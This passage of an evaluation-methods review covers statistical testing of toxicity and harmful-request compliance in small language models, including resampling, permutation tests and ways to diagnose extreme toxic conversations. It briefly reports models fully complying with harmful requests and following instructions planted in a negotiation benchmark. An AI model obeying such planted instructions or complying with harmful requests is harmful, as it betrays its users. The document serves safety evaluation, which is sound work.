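*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) measured toxicity in small models directly, but took only one reply to each of its 2,400 prompts, at temperature 0. Many of the prompts were chosen to provoke toxic text. The developers' own chat versions gave toxic replies to between 0.6 per cent (Gemma-2-2B) and 6.3 per cent (Llama-2-7B) of prompts. Fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset raised the rate from 0.6 to 6.0 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and from 3.9 to 6.4 per cent for Phi-3.5-mini.

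Hawkins and colleagues trained each model only once, but a tenfold increase is unlikely to depend on the training seed. The smaller increase for Phi-3.5-mini is less certain, because nobody knows how much the toxicity rate would vary between copies trained with different seeds. They also used a classifier for abuse aimed at groups such as religions or ethnicities, so the rates aren't comparable with those from Detoxify.

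### Twenty replies to each harmful prompt

Larsen's study, revised in October 2026, sent 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four small models. Each model received each request twenty times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled the 70,080 replies as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose replies did not all get the same label.

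| Tested model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All twenty replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The figures in the last column are higher partly because twenty replies are more likely than five to include some that differ. Llama's figure more than quadruples as temperature rises from 0 to 1, while Qwen 3's hardly changes above 0.3.

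Some of the disagreement is between refusal and partial compliance, which can be hard to tell apart. Toxicity labels have only two values, so Larsen's two-label results are a better comparison. Across the four models, the average share of prompts with mixed labels falls from 24.9 to 17.8 per cent if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4 per cent if it counts as refusal. For the two models that two judges scored, counting only the replies on which the judges agreed reduced the share from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent.

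Replies varied more on some topics than on others. Of 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89.3 per cent were unstable by Larsen's definition, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen suggests that replies vary more when it's unclear whether a request is harmful.

The figures for individual topics need some caution. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and reports that 22 per cent of 118 hacking requests and 20 per cent of 30 misinformation requests were also unstable. With the copyright requests, that makes about 132 unstable prompts, but the highest overall figure in the paper, 14.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, implies only 125 among all 876. Either some prompts belong to more than one topic or the figures come from different versions of the analysis.

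The study's emphasis on copyright also limits its value as evidence about toxicity. A model that sometimes recites a protected passage and sometimes declines may be entirely consistent in how it responds to insults.

Larsen also found that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends at least three replies per prompt, and more at higher temperatures. This suits a test of what a model usually does but not a search for rare toxic conversations, because the majority label would be "clean" for a scenario that turns toxic one time in fifty.

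Full compliance was rarer but often easy to reproduce. Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 produced at least one fully compliant reply. In half of those, the model complied in roughly half of its replies or more. Much of the risk therefore came from particular prompts with high compliance rates. If toxicity works the same way, narrow weaknesses like those described earlier are plausible.

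Twenty replies per prompt are too few to identify prompts that very rarely produce toxic output. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies per request, Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 63.9 per cent of requests and Olmo-3-7B to 17.9 per cent. With a single reply at temperature 0, the figures were 1.6 and 0.3 per cent. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The wording of the context also changes each time a conversation is repeated, so the risk of a toxic reply might vary just as widely between runs, but nobody has measured this.

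Studies disagree about whether a higher temperature makes small models more harmful on average. Larsen found the least full compliance at temperature 1. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased fulfilment for the models based on Llama and made no clear difference for those based on Mistral. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, took 100 replies per prompt and found that the failure rate rose from 5.5 per cent at temperature 0 to 7.6 per cent at temperature 1. An evaluator can't use these results to convert a toxicity rate measured at one temperature into the rate at another.

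### Rare results in small samples

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, look for the parts of a prompt that lead a model to produce output with a given characteristic, such as toxicity. Because the same prompt can produce different results each time it is run, they ask how likely it is to produce such output instead of relying on a single run. If a prompt led one model to write toxic text 27 per cent of the time and another model 3 per cent, someone who took one output from each would see two clean texts about 71 per cent of the time and might conclude that the models were equally safe.

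A percentage based on few cases varies more between runs than one based on many. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested small models as negotiators acting for a user and ran the full test with three seeds. Qwen3.5-9B's main success rate was 30, 30 and 29 per cent. It followed instructions planted in the conversation in 57, 46 and 47 per cent of the cases that contained them. There were fewer of these cases, so each one had more effect on the percentage.

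Even a fairly large sample may contain too few toxic outputs to compare. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, used Detoxify to score small models' continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-3B's average score was only 0.0027. Zhou also estimated the tail index, which describes how quickly scores become rarer as they get higher. Adding random noise to the model's input seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97, which would mean that very high scores had become relatively more common.

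The estimate depended on the highest 5 per cent of scores, which was 100 outputs. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, and the apparent effect almost disappeared. Takács's comparison of severe failures depends on only two conversations.

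## Testing whether an extreme conversation is chance

The simplest explanation for an extreme conversation is that every reply has the same small chance of being toxic, whatever came before it, and one conversation got many toxic replies by chance. An evaluator can test this by comparing the number of toxic replies with the number of conversations that contain them. Takács gives both figures for six models. The calculations below assume fifty conversations of twelve replies per model, as the percentages in the table imply.

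### The test in four steps

Step 1 is to estimate the toxicity rate, p. Llama3.2-3B gave 12 toxic replies out of 600, so p is 0.02.

Step 2 is to work out how many conversations should be flagged. With twelve independent replies, the expected share is

1 − (1 − p)^12.

For Llama3.2-3B this is 0.215, or about 11 conversations in fifty.

Step 3 is to find the chance that a given conversation is extreme, meaning that at least seven of its twelve replies are toxic. This is the binomial probability

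P(7 or more) = Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), for k from 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k replies are toxic. For Llama3.2-3B the result is about one in a billion.

Step 4 is to compare these figures with the data. Llama3.2-3B had nine flagged conversations and no extreme ones, which is close to what independent replies would produce.

| Tested model | Toxic replies | Toxicity rate | Flagged conversations expected | Flagged conversations observed |
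|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 12 | 2.0% | 10.8 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 1.0% | 5.7 | 4 |
| Zephyr-7B | 5 | 0.8% | 4.8 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11 | 1.8% | 10.0 | 5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27 | 4.5% | 21.2 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1.2% | 6.6 | 1 |

Mistral-Nemo-12B had fewer than half the expected number of flagged conversations, and one of them was extreme. If replies were independent, the chance that a given conversation would be extreme at this model's toxicity rate would be about 2 in 10 million. For Qwen2.5-7B, which gave all seven of its toxic replies in one conversation, the chance would be about 2 in 100 billion. Neither figure is the probability that replies are independent.

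### How the assumptions could fail

The published totals don't quite fit fifty conversations of twelve replies per model. If there were 400 conversations, divided evenly, each model had about 67 conversations of roughly ten replies. The same number of toxic replies would then be spread over more conversations by chance, so the shortage of flagged conversations would be more surprising. If the conversations varied greatly in length, the shortage would be less surprising, because the long ones would contain more of the toxic replies.

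The toxicity rate might also change from round to round. If it changes the same way in every conversation, this can't explain the extreme ones, because unequal rates with the same average make the number of toxic replies per conversation vary less than the binomial formula predicts. Here, they also make a count of seven or more even less likely.

Differences between conversations are a more serious problem. Varied opening messages, or a scorer that repeats the same mistake within a conversation, could make the replies fail the test even if one toxic reply did not make another more likely.

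### Shuffling the labels

The number of flagged conversations varies by chance, so the evaluator needs to know how far below the expected number it can easily fall. A permutation test measures this. The evaluator shuffles all 600 toxicity labels, deals them back out at twelve per conversation and counts the flagged conversations. Shuffling keeps the number of toxic replies the same but breaks any connection between a reply and its conversation. After several thousand shuffles, the evaluator calculates

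p-value = (b + 1) / (M + 1),

where M is the number of shuffles and b is how many of them gave as few flagged conversations as the real data, or fewer. The extra 1 is there because the real arrangement is itself one of the possible shuffles. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that published genetics research often got this wrong and understated p-values by about 1/M.

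Like the intraclass correlation, the test should cover one scenario at a time. If toxicity changes from round to round, the evaluator can shuffle each round's labels separately, so that a label from round three stays in round three. The test also works for conversations of different lengths, because shuffling doesn't change how many labels each conversation has.

With so few toxic replies, it is possible to calculate the answer exactly instead of shuffling. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first toxic reply can be anywhere. The second then has 11 places left in the same conversation out of 599 overall, the third has 10 out of 598, and so on:

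(11 × 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (599 × 598 × 597 × 596 × 595 × 594) ≈ 7 in a trillion.

The same kind of counting gives a p-value for each of the other models.

| Tested model | Chance of so few flagged conversations |
|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 6 in a million |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 in a trillion |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1 in a trillion |

Mixtral had no extreme conversation, but its toxic replies were far too concentrated to be independent, which a search for extreme conversations alone would have missed. Llama3.2-3B is the only model whose result is consistent with chance, and this depends on the assumed number of conversations. With 67 conversations of ten replies, its p-value would fall from 8 to about 4 per cent.

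Formulas can also be used to calculate a p-value. *Testing the Goodness of Fit of the Binomial Distribution* (Tarone, 1979) derives tests closely related to the dispersion ratio, which compares the variance of the counts with the binomial variance. *Tarone's Z Test* (O'Neill, 2020) provides code for one of these tests, using the normal distribution to approximate the p-value. This approximation is poor when toxic replies are rare. If Zephyr's five toxic replies were split two, two and one among its flagged conversations, the code would give a p-value of 0.0002, about a fortieth of the exact value of 0.008. Shuffling avoids this problem and takes a computer a few seconds.

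### Testing the worst conversation

The binomial probability in step 3 applies to a conversation chosen in advance. An evaluator who looks through fifty conversations and tests the worst one has had fifty chances to find something unusual. The formula from step 2 corrects for this, with the step 3 probability in place of p and 50 in place of 12. The correction raises Mistral-Nemo's figure from 2 in 10 million to about 1 in 80,000 and Qwen's from 2 in 100 billion to about 1 in 900 million, so simple luck remains an implausible explanation for either.

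The correction matters more for milder cases. At a toxicity rate of 2 per cent, a conversation has a 0.15 per cent chance of containing three or more toxic replies. The chance that at least one conversation does so is about 7 per cent in a set of fifty and about 37 per cent across six such sets, or 300 conversations. A conversation with three toxic replies might therefore look alarming but still be consistent with independent replies.

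### Testing many models

Testing several models creates the same problem. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, studied whether basketball players shoot in streaks, which is also a question about sequences of yes/no results. They note that ten tests at the usual 5 per cent level have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. With six models, the chance is 26 per cent.

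Their remedy is to sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its own threshold, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For six tests, the thresholds are 0.0085, 0.0102, 0.0127, 0.0170, 0.0253 and 0.05. An evaluator running six tests this way needs more than 99 shuffles, because the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0085 and 99 shuffles can't give one below 0.01.

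On Takács's data, all six models except Llama3.2-3B pass their thresholds. But the results for Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B are fragile. With one more flagged conversation each, with the same number of toxic replies, their p-values would have been 17 and 25 per cent respectively.

A high p-value is also weak evidence that replies are independent. Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that the basketball experiments, most of which recorded at least 100 shots per player, were too small to detect realistic streaks. Toxicity tests have even less usable data, because only the toxic replies can show clustering. A single toxic reply can't show it at all, and if a model gives two in 600, the strongest possible evidence is that both are in the same conversation, which happens by chance 1.8 per cent of the time.

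### When one conversation decides the result

In one of the basketball experiments, only one of the 26 players, known as Shooter 109, consistently failed the test of independence after Ritzwoller and Romano corrected for the number of players. He made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. Without him, streakiness was no longer significant in most of the tests on the whole group.

An evaluator can check toxicity results the same way, by removing the worst conversation and repeating the test. At least 15 of Mistral-Nemo's toxic replies came from its other eight flagged conversations. The chance that 15 toxic replies would fall in as few as eight of the remaining 49 conversations is about 1 in 11,000, and smaller if there were more than 15. Mistral-Nemo's toxic replies therefore cluster even without the extreme conversation.

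All of Qwen2.5-7B's toxic replies came from the extreme conversation, so its intraclass correlation of 0.55 depends entirely on that conversation. The test is still valid because one sufficiently improbable conversation is enough to reject independence.

### What rejecting independence means

Even when a very small p-value rules out that replies are independent and share one toxicity rate, chance could still be the reason one conversation turned toxic and the others did not.

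Suppose that each reply has a 1 in 600 chance of setting off a lasting change, after which every reply is toxic. The chance that at least one of fifty conversations changes by round six, early enough to contain seven toxic replies, is then about 39 per cent. If replies were independent, the chance of such an extreme conversation among Qwen's fifty would be about 1 in 900 million, because it would require seven unlikely events instead of one.

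Rejecting the chance explanation shows only that toxic replies cluster within conversations. The cause could be the model, the partner, the scenario or the scorer, so the result does not show that the model has a weakness or was hostile.

### Giving each conversation its own rate

The beta-binomial model, which lies behind the link between the intraclass correlation and the dispersion ratio, is a common alternative to the binomial. It draws each conversation's toxicity rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The model needs only the average rate p and the intraclass correlation ρ, which set the shape of the curve:

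α = p × (1 − ρ) / ρ and β = (1 − p) × (1 − ρ) / ρ.

The chance of x toxic replies among m is then

C(m, x) × B(x + α, m − x + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, which most statistics software can calculate.

For Mistral-Nemo, p is 0.045. Setting ρ to one third makes the expected number of flagged conversations match the nine that Takács observed. The expected number of extreme conversations is then one in fifty, which also matches the observed number.

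| Mistral-Nemo-12B, fifty conversations | One rate for all | A rate for each conversation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | 21.2 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Extreme conversations | 0.00001 | 1.0 | 1 |

Two matching numbers are a weak test of the beta-binomial model. Garren, Smith and colleagues point out in *On a likelihood-based goodness-of-fit test of the beta-binomial model* that the model's fit may need testing. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), who fitted the same model to repeated runs on coding problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, warn that the fit is sensitive when α and β are far below 1. Here α is only 0.09. A full count of conversations by number of toxic replies would allow a better check, but Takács doesn't publish one.

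The beta-binomial model has worked well on other repeated outputs. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to judge whether answers were correct, ten times per answer. On the balanced half of their test, the intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93. For one type of error, the 95 per cent intervals from a method that assumed independent judgments missed the true value in all 42 settings. With a beta-binomial version, intervals on the balanced half contained the true value about 90 per cent of the time. The language models made each judgment separately, so one judgment could not influence the next, and the correlation came from differences between the answers. In a conversation, earlier replies can influence later ones, so a good fit is harder to interpret.

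### Why counts can't identify the cause

Toxic replies can cluster because some conversations are riskier from the start, or because each toxic reply makes another more likely. Statisticians studying disease and accidents faced the same two possibilities. They called the first "false" contagion and the second "true" contagion, according to *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016). In 1920, Greenwood and Yule assumed that risks differed from the start. In 1923, Eggenberger and Pólya assumed that each event made another more likely. Both pairs arrived at the same distribution of counts, as the mathematician William Feller later pointed out.

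Pólya's urn shows how this can happen. The urn contains red balls for toxic replies and black balls for clean ones. After each draw, the ball goes back with extra balls of the same colour, so each reply makes another of the same kind more likely. In an urn set to match the Mistral-Nemo example, the first reply has a 4.5 per cent chance of being toxic. The second has a 36 per cent chance if the first was toxic and a 3 per cent chance if it was clean. After twelve draws, the urn gives exactly the same probability for every count of toxic replies as the beta-binomial model, in which no reply affects any other.

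Even the order of the replies doesn't help in this case. *Curing Epidemics on Networks using a Polya Contagion Model* (2017) describes the urn's draws as exchangeable, meaning the same results are equally likely in any order. The same is true of the replies in a conversation with a fixed toxicity rate.

The order of replies is useful if one toxic reply permanently changes the conversation. An evaluator can test for this by shuffling the toxicity labels within each conversation, which changes their order but not the number of toxic replies. This method goes back to Wald and Wolfowitz, who proposed in *Abstracts of Papers* (1943) comparing the order of a series of values with all its possible rearrangements.

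Shuffling also avoids a bias in the more obvious method of comparing how often replies are toxic after a toxic reply with how often they are toxic after a clean one. In short sequences, the first figure tends to be too low. By the formula that Ritzwoller and Romano quote, even if the replies in a twelve-reply conversation were independent, they would on average appear 9 percentage points less likely to be toxic after a toxic reply than after a clean one. Shuffled conversations have the same bias, so it cancels out when the real conversation is compared with them.

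Takács doesn't publish the order of the replies, but readers can work it out for Qwen's extreme conversation. The first toxic reply came in round six, there were seven toxic replies, and no conversation had more than twelve rounds, so every reply from round six to round twelve must have been toxic. Seven toxic replies can fall in twelve rounds in 792 orders, and only six of those keep them all together. A fixed rate and Pólya's urn both make every order equally likely, so under either one an unbroken run had a 0.8 per cent chance.

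This is some evidence that the conversation changed in round six and stayed changed, but it comes from a single case, and the pattern was noticed afterwards. The model's first toxic reply may have led to the other six, or the partner may have started making a request in round six that the model answered with a quotation every time, and the twelve labels would be the same either way.

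## Finding the cause of an extreme conversation

An evaluator who saved the transcript can look for the cause of an extreme conversation by rerunning parts of it with one thing changed.

| Step | One possible result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the transcript | The toxic replies only quote the partner, so they are echoes | The model insults the partner in its own words, so it became hostile |
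| 2. Replay the recorded seeds | The same text appears, so the log is complete | Different text appears, so the set-up isn't fully repeatable |
| 3. Restart many times just before the first toxic reply | Most new replies are toxic, so the preceding text triggers a weakness | Few are toxic, so the original reply was a rare draw |
| 4. Replace the first toxic reply with a clean one and continue | Later replies are clean, so the toxic reply kept the conversation toxic | Later replies are still toxic, so the cause lies in the partner's messages or the earlier text |
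| 5. Give the partner's messages to another model | It also turns toxic, so the messages would affect many models | It stays clean, so the weakness is specific to the tested model |
| 6. Change the two temperatures separately | The partner's temperature matters more, so the trigger is something the partner happens to write | The tested model's temperature matters more, so the trigger is one of its own less likely word choices |

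No published study appears to have taken a small model's toxic conversation through all six steps, so the worked examples below use invented results.

### Read the transcript

The evaluator starts with the first toxic reply and the partner's message just before it. If the scorer labeled harmless text as toxic, the investigation can stop there. Otherwise, the evaluator checks whether the reply contains new insults or repeats the partner's, and looks for what led the model to write it.

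*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) provides useful categories for the cause of a toxic message. The researchers read 500 conversations from a public log of real users, each with at least one message that OpenAI's moderation tool had given a fairly high score. For the most toxic message in each conversation, they judged whether the other side had demanded it, provoked it, hinted at it or done nothing to prompt it. Many of the models in the log had about 13 billion parameters, just above the limit for a small model.

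A user who asks for a hateful speech demands toxicity. A user who tells the model to play a pirate who is allowed to insult people provokes toxicity rather than demanding it, because a good-natured pirate would also fit the instruction. Another user wanted funnier names for a newsreel company covering the Battle of Midway, and the model suggested "Sink the Japanese". The researchers classed the request as a hint, because plenty of jokes would have answered it without suggesting violence.

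Users had demanded or provoked most of the toxicity. Models rarely became toxic without provocation, and the researchers attributed those cases to confusing prompts. They also disagreed with the moderation tool on 8 per cent of the conversations, which is another reason to read a conversation before running further tests.

These results are only a rough guide to conversations with a hostile partner. The toxic content in the log included sexual and violent material, which many users had openly requested, but someone who insults a model isn't necessarily asking for insults back. An evaluator can still apply the same categories to an extreme conversation, and should apply them to every toxic reply, because the partner may have demanded the first toxic reply and done little to prompt the rest.

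### Replay the recorded seeds

Replaying the run with the same random draws tests the set-up rather than the model. If the same text comes out, the log contains everything that determined the conversation, and the evaluator can rely on it for restarts. But the replay doesn't count as a second toxic conversation, because the same draws would reproduce the toxic output whether it was a fluke or a weakness in the model.

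If the replayed text differs from the original, the evaluator should look for the first word that changed. A change in the opening reply suggests a wrong setting or a different software version. A change after several hundred matching words is more likely due to rounding. A replay that diverges and produces no toxic output is a new run, so it doesn't show that the original toxicity was a fluke.

Rescoring the original transcript is also useful. If the scores change even though the text is identical, the problem is in the scorer.

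### Restart before the first toxic reply

To restart a conversation, the evaluator gives the model the saved text through the partner's last message before the first toxic reply. The model then writes fifty new replies to that message, each with a new seed, which takes two and a half minutes at three seconds per reply. In Qwen2.5-7B's extreme conversation, the restart would be in round six. The new count excludes the original toxic reply because the evaluator used it to choose the restart point.

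If 45 of the 50 new replies are toxic, the preceding text makes toxicity likely, and anyone who recreates that text will get a similar result. If only one is toxic, the original toxic reply was unlikely, and the evaluator then has to explain why further toxic replies followed it.

Restarting the conversation from several points and continuing each restart to round twelve shows where the risk rose. In the example below, each figure is the share of fifty restarted conversations that became extreme.

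| Restart point | Extreme conversations |
|---|---|
| Opening message | 2% |
| End of round five | 4% |
| After the partner's message in round six | 60% |
| After the model's reply in round six | 96% |

Here the partner's sixth message caused most of the increase, and the model's reply made an extreme conversation almost certain. If the figure had stayed at 4 per cent until the model replied, the reply would have been the turning point.

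In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to single answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They went through each answer one token at a time, tried every alternative token that the model had at least a 5 per cent chance of choosing, and generated thirty continuations from each. For one question about an actress, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token. After that, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara.

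The researchers detected at least one such turning point in 63 per cent of answers to a letter puzzle, 7 per cent of short stories and none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle. They suggest that one changed token could also lead to harmful language, but they didn't test this. Their 5 per cent cut-off would miss the rarer words that might start a toxic conversation. The method also used about a million tokens per answer, so restarting once per message is more practical for a long conversation.

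Restarting can itself change a model's behaviour. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) restarted a model with 8 billion parameters at the 25th and 200th tokens of its answers to exam questions, and accuracy dropped. The paper's explanation, that the model had already committed itself to a line of reasoning, doesn't fully explain the drop. If a model continues a random selection of its own unfinished answers under the original settings, they should be as accurate on average as its uninterrupted answers. Either the selection wasn't random or something about the restart differed from the original run.

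An evaluator can check for this by cutting a random sample of the fifty conversations at the same round and restarting those too. Their average toxicity from that round onwards should roughly match what it was in the original runs. If it doesn't, the restarted model may be receiving slightly different text, for instance because the software left out the markers that separate messages.

### Replace the first toxic reply

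The evaluator continues the conversation fifty times with the toxic reply in place and fifty times with a clean reply instead, then compares the later rounds. The clean reply should be one the model wrote during the restarts, because one written by the evaluator could change the conversation in other ways. Using several clean replies makes the result depend less on any one of them.

Replacing a toxic first reply with a clean one can distinguish between two explanations that fit the counts equally well. In the Mistral-Nemo example, Pólya's urn and a separate fixed rate for each conversation both gave a 36 per cent chance of a toxic second reply after a toxic first one. The replacement would lower the chance of a toxic second reply to 3 per cent if toxic replies cause further toxic replies, as in the urn, but leave it at 36 per cent if some conversations simply have a higher rate.

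Every run uses the same model and starts with an empty context, so by round six only the text so far can make one conversation more likely than another to turn toxic. If replacing the toxic reply doesn't change the rate of toxic replies that follow, the evaluator should look for the cause in the partner's messages and the model's earlier clean replies.

The partner also receives the replacement reply and may become less provocative as a result. A test with a live partner therefore measures the full effect of the toxic reply, including any effect through the partner. Replaying the partner's recorded messages isolates the effect on the tested model, but some of those messages may refer to the reply that the evaluator removed.

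Smaller changes can narrow down the cause further. Deleting only the quoted insults tests whether those words matter or whether the model is copying the format of its earlier reply. Repeating the system prompt at the restart point tests whether the instruction to be helpful lost influence as the conversation got longer.

### Give another model the same messages

The evaluator can either send the other model only the partner's messages, so that it writes all its own replies, or give it the whole transcript up to the first toxic reply and ask for the next one. The whole transcript keeps the partner's messages in their original context, but the other model has to continue a conversation it didn't write, and it may imitate the tested model's style.

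One comparison model isn't enough, since it might be unusually cautious. If three other small models each quote the partner's insults in about half of fifty replies, the tested model's behaviour is ordinary. It may still be unacceptable, but choosing a different small model won't solve the problem. If the others almost never quote the insults, the tested model has a weakness of its own, and its developer may be able to train it away.

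### Change one temperature at a time

The evaluator can run the scenario with only the tested model's temperature lowered, then with only the partner's lowered. Comparing these settings from the opening message would take hundreds of runs, because an extreme conversation may occur only once in fifty runs. Starting from a point where the risk has already risen needs far fewer runs.

Laban and Hayashi provide the best evidence on how the two temperatures affect a conversation. They measure unreliability as the gap between a model's very good and very bad runs. They split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, into several pieces. GPT-4o-mini played a user who revealed at most one piece per round. Fifteen models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each instruction ten times, and the experiment produced more than 200,000 simulated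 conversations.

On average, the models scored 39 per cent lower when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Their best runs got only 16 per cent worse, but their unreliability rose by 112 per cent. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept about 95 per cent of their original score, so splitting up the wording wasn't the main reason for the drop.

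In another experiment, the researchers varied the temperatures of the tested model and the simulated user separately. The table shows the unreliability of GPT-4o-mini as the tested model, in points out of 100.

| Set-up | Tested model at 1.0 | At 0.5 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction in one message | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Conversation, user at 1.0 | 49.8 | 46.8 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, user at 0.5 | 31.7 | 34.0 | 40.5 |
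| Conversation, user at 0 | 38.5 | 28.0 | 30.5 |

Setting the model's temperature to 0 cut unreliability by more than half when the model received a single message. In conversation with a user at temperature 1, the same change left the gap at about 50 points. Most tasks scored each run as a pass or a fail, so an average gap of 50 means that roughly half the instructions had a real mix of passes and failures.

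Laban and Hayashi conclude that lowering the temperature doesn't make conversations reliable. But with GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, lowering the simulated user's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the gap from 51.0 to 30.5 points. Much of the variation between GPT-4o-mini's runs therefore seems to have come from differences in the simulated user's phrasing. Lowering the tested model's own temperature helped the larger GPT-4o somewhat more, reducing the gap from 41.0 to 31.8 points when the user's temperature was 1.

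A gap of about 30 points remained for both models even with both temperatures at 0. The researchers attribute the gap to small early differences that grew as the conversations went on. Such differences can still occur at temperature 0 on an online service, but two small models on one graphics card should mostly produce the same conversation each time at that setting. Fifty such runs would provide little more than one observation, so moderate temperatures are more informative for this step.

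The experiment measured task scores, and a user who reveals information slowly is very different from one who is abusive. Still, the results suggest that we shouldn't assume a low temperature for the tested model will prevent extreme conversations, because a conversation can still take an unusual course if the partner's wording varies.

Laban and Hayashi also found that a conversation's history can lower a model's performance. When the user restated the whole instruction at the end, GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 50.4 to 66.5, but it scored 84.4 when it received the same instruction as a list without any earlier conversation. The researchers attribute this partly to models relying on their own earlier wrong answers. A model that continues a pattern of quoted insults would be making a similar mistake, though nobody has tested the two together.

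*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, September 2026), a follow-up, found a smaller effect in models that look up documents before answering. Handa and Azad ran each of 750 questions five times in every set-up, for a total of 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. Four of the models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, which is within or close to this report's limit for a small model. Splitting a question over several rounds raised unreliability from 13.4 to 19.7 points, an increase of 47 per cent, while the best-case score fell by 1.9 points.

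Gemma-4-31B, one of the larger models, lost only 0.7 points on average in conversation, but its unreliability nearly doubled. This change would not be visible from the average alone. Similarly, the average toxicity rate could stay stable over the rounds while the number of extreme conversations grows.

### What happened after the first toxic reply

Takács didn't restart any conversations, but the published averages give some information about what followed a toxic reply. In Llama3.2-3B's nine flagged conversations, the first toxic reply came in round 3.22 on average. If every conversation ran for twelve rounds, 79 replies came after the first toxic one in those nine conversations, and three of them were toxic. The table gives the same calculation for all six models, again assuming fifty conversations each. The middle column is the chance that a reply is toxic when no earlier reply in the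 conversation was toxic.

| Tested model | Toxic while the conversation is clean | Toxic after the first toxic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 1.7% | 4% (3 of 79) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.7% | 6% (2 of 31) |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.5% | 11% (2 of 18) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.9% | 19% (6 of 31) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.7% | 33% (18 of 55) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 100% (6 of 6) |

Llama3.2-3B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were equally likely to produce a first toxic reply. Llama almost always went back to clean replies afterwards, whereas about a third of Mistral-Nemo's later replies were toxic. The models therefore differed in how long the toxicity lasted, which a test that stopped at the first toxic reply would not have measured.

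Qwen would have less than a 5 per cent chance of giving six more toxic replies in a row if the risk for each were below about 60 per cent. This suggests that the risk rose steeply from 0.2 per cent to about 60 per cent or more, although the evidence comes from a single conversation.

For every model, the rate of toxic replies was higher after a toxic reply than before one, but without the replacement test this can't show that the first toxic reply caused the later ones.

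### Did the models echo their partner?

Takács measured echoes by looking for word pairs that appeared in both the model's toxic replies and the partner's toxic messages. Thirty of the 31 flagged conversations contained such pairs. The paper concludes that repetition is the main way toxicity spreads in a conversation.

The count of 30 out of 31 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper doesn't give the overlap for clean replies. Any two English texts of 150 words are likely to share word pairs such as "you are" or "of the", so a clean reply that quoted nothing would probably share some with the partner's messages too. The count could therefore be close to the normal rate.

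The paper also gives an average overlap of 51.32 without a unit. If this is a percentage, the models copied about half of their word pairs, far more than common phrases could explain. If it is the number of shared pairs per conversation, it is weaker evidence of copying, because a flagged conversation contained about two toxic replies with perhaps 300 pairs in total.

The replies Takács quotes are better evidence because they clearly repeat the partner's words. One, described earlier, answers a numbered list of insults. Another lists abusive sentences and suggests a kinder version of each. But one flagged conversation had no shared pairs, which conflicts with the paper's statement that all toxic replies involved repetition.

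A better measure would calculate what share of each reply consists of sequences of about five words copied from the partner, since sequences that long rarely match by accident. The evaluator could then compare toxic replies with clean ones from the same round. If 40 per cent of a typical toxic reply is copied, against 3 per cent of a clean one, copying distinguishes the toxic replies. If the figures are 40 and 35 per cent, the model copies all the time, and the score depends on the content of the partner's messages. Comparing replies with the partner's messages from a different run would show how much overlap arises by chance.

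Even a large difference would not identify the cause, because Detoxify tends to flag quoted insults. The overlap shows where the toxic words came from, but the evaluator still needs to find out why the model quoted them in that conversation and not in the other 49.

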